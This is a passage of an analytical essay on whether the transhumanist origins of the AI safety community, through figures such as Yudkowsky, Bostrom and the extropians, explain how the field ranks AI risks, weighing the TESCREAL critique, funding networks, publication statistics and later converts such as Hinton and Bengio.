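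The speakers' lists and Thiel's investment are well documented, but the story of how one led to the other depends more on people's memories. As journalists tell it, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Transformer's *Book Review* concludes that the "resulting investment" helped to launch the race Yudkowsky had been warning against. It probably did, because few investors would then have backed a company trying to build human-level AI. But nobody can show that DeepMind would have failed without that party, and neural networks were about to improve dramatically in university labs anyway.

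Legg's history is better evidence of influence. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He thought superintelligence was possible and dangerous, and he worked on building it.

Yudkowsky mattered a great deal to these companies and Kurzweil apparently less, but the reason is a matter of opinion. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* attributes Yudkowsky's influence to the community's ideas about reasoning, which technically minded people in Silicon Valley found credible. The participant also notes that Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit brand in 2012 and that little came of it.

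OpenAI is a similar case. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman wrote this on social media more than seven years after that decision, and he was at least partly teasing a critic.

The documents from 2015 support a more modest claim. In a February blog post, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later released in their lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. OpenAI's announcement in December named Thiel among its donors. Altman's reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's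 in *The Plan to Singularity*, except that Altman wanted to get ahead of Google rather than nanotechnology.

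## How much do the origins explain?

Transhumanist hopes did not settle everyone's priorities, but they may still have decided which dangers one small group put first and, through that group, what a much larger field worries about now. For that to be right, four things have to be true:

1. The founders of the early safety community shared transhumanist beliefs.
2. Those beliefs favoured some risks over others.
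3. Institutions and money carried the founders' ranking forward to people who came later.
4. Without the founders, the field would have ranked the risks differently.

Anyone can check the founders' beliefs in the mailing list archives. The last claim is counterfactual, so the evidence for it can only be indirect.

### Seven movements in one acronym

The archives leave little doubt that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and most of their early colleagues started out as techno-optimists. Some critics apply the same description to a much larger group. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do any intellectual task, because of a particular set of beliefs. Gebru and Torres call these beliefs TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism,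 cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism, which Goertzel promotes, is the hope of settling and eventually re-engineering the universe. Rationalism here means LessWrong's project of learning to reason better.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcribed discussion with Gebru, Torres, a former longtermist, explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand, because Bostrom alone had ties to so many of these movements that listing them every time made the draft unmanageable.

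Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements in the TESCREAL bundle back to eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, they used leading figures' own writings, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. The first eugenicists tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists hoped genetic engineering could do it within a single generation, and transhumanists wanted to go beyond humanity. Gebru and Torres also find that the seven movements share many members, promise either utopia or apocalypse, and attach great importance to IQ.

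Transhumanism does have roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. Racist ideas also appeared on the extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom wrote in the mid-1990s that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing messages.

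The same ancestry has led to very different politics. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by Bell and Taillandier, begins its history of transhumanism in Britain between the world wars with two socialist scientists, J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, who thought humanity had to abolish capitalism to transform itself. Haldane accused mainstream eugenicists of using obsolete biology to justify inequality, though he still wanted to stop the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. Anyone predicting the movement's future from its roots in 1930 would have expected it to favor a planned economy, not the free markets Max More favored. Each generation kept some of the old ideas and dropped others, and the movement's ancestry doesn't explain which ones.

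Gebru and Torres were also trying to explain why people build AGI, which is a different question from why safety researchers rank risks as they do. They treat safety largely as a cover. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page about the paper on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". That may well describe some companies now, but it does not fit the Singularity Institute in 2001, which had no product to defend and hardly any critics outside a few mailing lists.

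Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the acronym turns people who disagree into followers of one ideology. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from governments. Brennan does accept that both men assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly shape the future. But Brennan writes that Republicans and Democrats would also look alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech. The comparison is a good one and shows how little the acronym can explain, since the peasant would learn something important about America but couldn't predict how anyone would vote.

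Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working on AGI holds these beliefs. The effective altruists who later supplied much of the money were a mixed group. Toby Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 defending human enhancement, but the organisation he co-founded in 2009 asked its members to give money to fight poverty. Karnofsky came from a hedge fund and criticised the Singularity Institute for years before supporting its cause.

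### From beliefs to a ranking

Even among committed transhumanists, different beliefs favoured different risks. Taillandier found three visions of the future in transhumanist writing, which she calls Promethean (based on the free individual), spontaneous (based on the market) and scalar (based on adding up everyone's interests).

The scalar vision gives people a strong reason to put extinction first, while the spontaneous one gives more reason to fear a world government. So the claim that transhumanist beliefs favoured a focus on extinction risk fits Bostrom much better than More. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, a companion essay, finds similar variety among libertarian, liberal and conservative writers, whose posthuman futures range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. Taillandier draws on transhumanists' writings and the politics of the time. This evidence can show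 which ideas people carried over and how they changed them, but it seldom reveals hidden motives.

Torres argues for a tighter connection. In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told Sirius that existential risk originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. In the discussion with Gebru, Torres added that Bostrom expanded the definition a year later to include utilitarian considerations.

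Bostrom's papers only partly support this. His 2002 definition of existential risk is almost identical to the one in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), and neither mentions posthumans. The transhumanism appears in the 2002 paper's categories, which count a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster. Torres is right that transhumanism influenced the concept, but a person can accept Bostrom's definition without wanting a posthuman future.

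Two other habits may have affected the ranking of risks more than the hope of living forever. Bell and Taillandier find that both socialist and liberal transhumanists expected more from re-engineering human beings than from designing better institutions, and gave scientific or economic elites a vital role in choosing humanity's priorities. The Singularity Institute's plan shared both features, since a few very clever people would build a mind that could solve the problems politicians had failed to solve. Anyone who thinks this way will tend to see an unjust court as a minor problem that better minds will fix later, and will not worry enough about who appointed the people building those minds.

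Hughes resisted these habits, but he had little influence on the people who worked on superintelligence.

### Was safety a disguise?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, makes a much stronger claim about motives, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In this account, leading transhumanists realised around 2000 that open techno-optimism was putting people off, so they began warning about the technologies they wanted to build. They later presented the same programme as concern for future generations. Gleiberman calls the technique inoculation. A movement that admits the dangers of its own project is harder to attack and can present itself as the best group to manage them. On this view, constant talk about making superintelligence safe also encourages people to assume that somebody will build it.

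Gleiberman's main evidence of intent is Hughes's 2002 programme for democratic transhumanism. Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action that would make new technologies safe and available to everyone. He clearly thought this would win them allies, but he published the advice openly, and he was a critic of Yudkowsky. Gleiberman cites nothing to show that Yudkowsky or the founders of effective altruism were following Hughes's strategy.

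The dates also don't fit very well with the idea that warning about AI was a public relations strategy. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about superintelligence by 2001, a year before Hughes's document, and had argued about the danger on mailing lists that outsiders rarely read. The people on those lists were already transhumanists, so a public relations strategy would have had little use there.

The paper is more convincing about what stayed the same. Gleiberman quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy on an astronomical scale, comparable to AGI wiping out humanity. Soares now campaigns for a worldwide halt. The two positions are consistent if he wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once somebody knows how to do it safely. That would be a transhumanist reason for caution.

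Gleiberman also examines what the funding led to. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and a colleague $1,145,000 under the heading of AI safety. Abbeel also co-founded Covariant, a company whose robots pick goods in warehouses and replace the people who used to do it. Cases like this suggest that safety funding can speed up ordinary AI development, though Abbeel's involvement in both is weak evidence that the grant contributed much to the robots. But Gleiberman writes that such funding accelerates harms "even if inadvertently", which fits poorly with the idea of a Trojan horse, because a Trojan horse requires someone to know what is hidden inside.

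### How the ranking spread

Ideas can spread without any plot. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this happened in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge, and looked at four of its activities:

- online forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
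- research papers
- prize competitions.

Their example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity. The student looks for a career that will do the most good, takes a job building language models, and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. The people who recommend the books also know about the jobs and mostly worry about the same things, though nobody has deceived the student.

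A community can use prizes to invite criticism while still controlling what the criticism is about. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. A good argument that AI was harmless could have won, but an argument that the fund should care more about police surveillance would have been off topic. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company a few weeks later, but the community continued without it.

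Ahmed and colleagues show how the founders' ranking of risks can reach people who have no interest in transhumanism. They can't show that AI safety is unusually closed, because they chose not to examine other communities in the same depth, and every academic field has its own journals, mentors and prizes.

The network is small and well funded. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field from Yudkowsky through Bostrom to Russell's centre at Berkeley. It reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many training programmes depend on a tight circle of donors connected to effective altruism. Researchers, company staff and grantmakers are often friends, colleagues or partners.

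Universities helped create this closed world by refusing to take the subject seriously. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda on human extinction, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another AI researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. People who can't get university posts or government grants have to rely on the few donors who already agree with them, which gives those donors a lot of influence over what the field studies.

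The donors' influence has weakened. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that compares grants with research, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when about half a dozen national institutes and agencies began funding safety work. Investors, who expect a return, have put roughly another $268 million into safety start-ups. Researchers also did not simply follow the grants. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. That comparison depends on which grants the post counted, since companies pay for much interpretability work through salaries. The donors' preferences probably mattered most before 2015, when hardly anyone else was funding the field.

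### The argument in 2026

Silva uses Gebru and Torres's history to explain why safety researchers so rarely write about racism. On this view, the omission arises because the community took its idea of intelligence from people who ranked human beings by worth.

Silva set out three expectations and said beforehand what would contradict each of them. Papers on racial harm would not spread through the mainstream conferences as safety grew. Safety researchers would seldom use evidence from people, audits or systems in use. And authors would describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem. All three expectations held. The table gives some of the results:

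| Papers that ... | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva's definitions again account for some of the difference. The vocabulary check is harder to explain this way, because Silva's language model recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its category. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. Several of the 254 found that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to align a model, worked badly for speakers of African American English. In those cases the safety measure itself caused the harm, but the researchers still published the finding as ethics.

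This is good evidence about the field's boundaries today but much weaker evidence about eugenics, because the data start in 2020 and other explanations predict the same results. For example, a researcher who has never heard of transhumanism will also use automated metrics, since they take few resources to run and conferences accept them.

One of Silva's results counts against the idea that later researchers directly inherited the founders' ranking of risks. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, AI that schemes against its makers, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Papers on interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and alignment training made up 72%. The 1.3% understates concern about catastrophe, because many people study interpretability out of that concern and a lot of work on scheming never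 goes to a conference. But researchers who wanted to please a language-model company would have chosen a fairly similar set of topics.

### Would others have put it first?

The fear of losing control to machines is older than the extropians. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about "the dominance of the machine" and treats such fears as inherent in how people think about AI. But neither Wiener nor Good founded an organisation to deal with the problem. When computer scientists with no connection to transhumanism did organise, they put other dangers first.

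In 1981 computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto started a mailing list that became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. They worked in the same industry and the same part of California as many extropians. They worried that a computer error might start a nuclear war, argued that nobody could trust the software for Ronald Reagan's missile defence system, and later campaigned for privacy. The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War explains many of these concerns, but it does show that technically minded Californians could think hard about dangerous computers without coming to worry about superintelligence.

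A closer comparison is the panel of members that the main American association of AI researchers asked in 2008 and 2009 to consider the long-term effects of their work. By then Yudkowsky and Omohundro had published their main arguments. The panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, though it wanted more research on making complex systems behave predictably. Without the early safety community, this would probably have remained the field's official view for several more years.

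These cases make it fairly likely that somebody else would have ranked the risks differently around 2005. They are weaker evidence about 2026, because a number of prominent researchers with no background in transhumanism later came to fear the same thing.

### Three late converts

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio matter to this argument because they could have reached their conclusions independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them judges questions like this correctly 70% of the time, and that the odds are even before any of them gives an opinion. If all three independently agree that superintelligence is a serious danger, the odds that they are right rise to 0.7³ against 0.3³, or about 13 to 1. If two of them are only repeating the third, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as from one opinion alone.

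Russell was already asking "What if we do succeed?" in 1995, in a section of that name in the first edition of his textbook. But the third edition, from 2009, discusses Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, so he knew the community's argument several years before he campaigned on the subject. Money doesn't explain his change of emphasis, because he was warning the public in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy paid for his centre.

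Hinton heard the argument from Bostrom in person. The New Yorker described them talking at a meeting in London in 2015, when Hinton said he was "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He kept working on AI anyway because he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet". He put superintelligence ahead of political misuse only in 2023, after deciding that digital minds might learn better than brains do, partly because copies of a program can share what each of them learns.

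Bengio signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015. Two years later, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for safety research by his group in Montreal and by colleagues at McGill University. He began warning the public about extinction in 2023, after ChatGPT was released.

None of the three came to the worry independently, so 13 to 1 is too generous. But Hinton and Bengio had known about the argument for at least eight years without making it their priority, and they changed their minds when AI systems improved. If they had just absorbed the community's beliefs, they would probably have done so earlier. The converts therefore show that people can accept the argument without the transhumanism, but not that anyone would have had it ready in 2023 without the mailing lists.

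### Judging an argument by its source

Even if the whole causal story were true, and nobody would fear superintelligence today without the magazine Max More started, the fear might still be justified. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Haldane's socialism, for example, is no evidence against his mathematics of natural selection. Nor do the extropians' unusual customs, such as their special handshake, give us any reason to think a superintelligence would be friendly.

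Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will wipe out humanity in the next century at about one in a thousand. If that were the only risk, a longtermist might seriously consider banning aeroplanes. But Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, a hundred times higher, so he thinks AI deserves more attention. Someone who shared Ord's philosophy but reversed the two estimates could spend their life working on climate change.

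This works for comparing one extinction risk with another, but not for comparing extinction with the injury to patients whom a hospital's program passed over. Nobody on either side thinks that program will end the human race, so ranking the patients' injury far below a small chance of extinction requires a view about what matters as well as an estimate of the odds. Brennan's remark that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it" is therefore too strong.

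Origins do matter when people have to take an estimate on trust. Nobody can measure the chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone, so most readers rely on experts. It is reasonable to ask whether those experts chose their field because they already believed the risk was high. It is also reasonable to ask whether sceptics whose salaries depend on selling AI are influenced by that interest.

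The rule also applies in the critics' favor. According to the abstract of Gebru and Torres's paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but can't properly test one meant to do everything. This is a sensible engineering objection whether or not eugenicists had anything to do with AGI. It is also close to what Yudkowsky now says about systems whose makers don't understand them, and both he and Torres want people to stop building such systems.

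### Explanations that don't need transhumanism

The simplest alternative explanation is that AI before about 2015 was too weak to do much harm. No chatbot of 2005 could have helped anyone make a nerve agent, so only people willing to speculate about the distant future had much reason to worry. This explains why misuse became a higher priority as the models improved, and why practical engineers were slow to join the safety community.

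It does less to explain the lack of interest in discrimination, because computers were already discriminating, and seeing this didn't require very good AI. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had been using a program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The programmer had designed it to imitate the school's earlier decisions. In 1996, the year More posted version 2.6 of his principles, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems.

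A division of labour can explain why a dozen people chose a problem that others ignored, but not why people in the field have called other problems unimportant. For example, when an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva).

Gleiberman emphasises the donors' interests. Technology billionaires would presumably rather hear about a hypothetical machine than about how their own companies treat workers. The simple version of this theory doesn't fit the order of events, since Yudkowsky had settled on his ranking before Thiel or Tallinn gave him any money, and Tallinn got involved after reading Yudkowsky's work. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, long after they had started funding safety research.

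Donors can still influence a field without inventing its ideas. If ten small groups each worry about a different AI risk and billionaires fund the two whose concerns they find congenial, those two concerns will look like the whole field a decade later. A donor who made a fortune at Facebook, for example, would have been unlikely to fund a group that wanted to break up the company. This kind of selection is plausible but very hard to prove, because most groups that never got a grant left no records.

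The founders were also an unusually narrow set of people. The extropians in Hughes's polling were mostly young men, and Gleiberman describes effective altruists as overwhelmingly white men from privileged backgrounds. People notice dangers that affect them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, began studying face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A white programmer could have used the same software for years without noticing the problem.

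The early safety community was mostly men from fairly similar backgrounds, which probably explains better than transhumanism why it paid so little attention to discrimination. But this can't explain why the community worried about superintelligence instead, because most AI researchers in 2005 were also men from fairly similar backgrounds, and hardly any of them worried about it.
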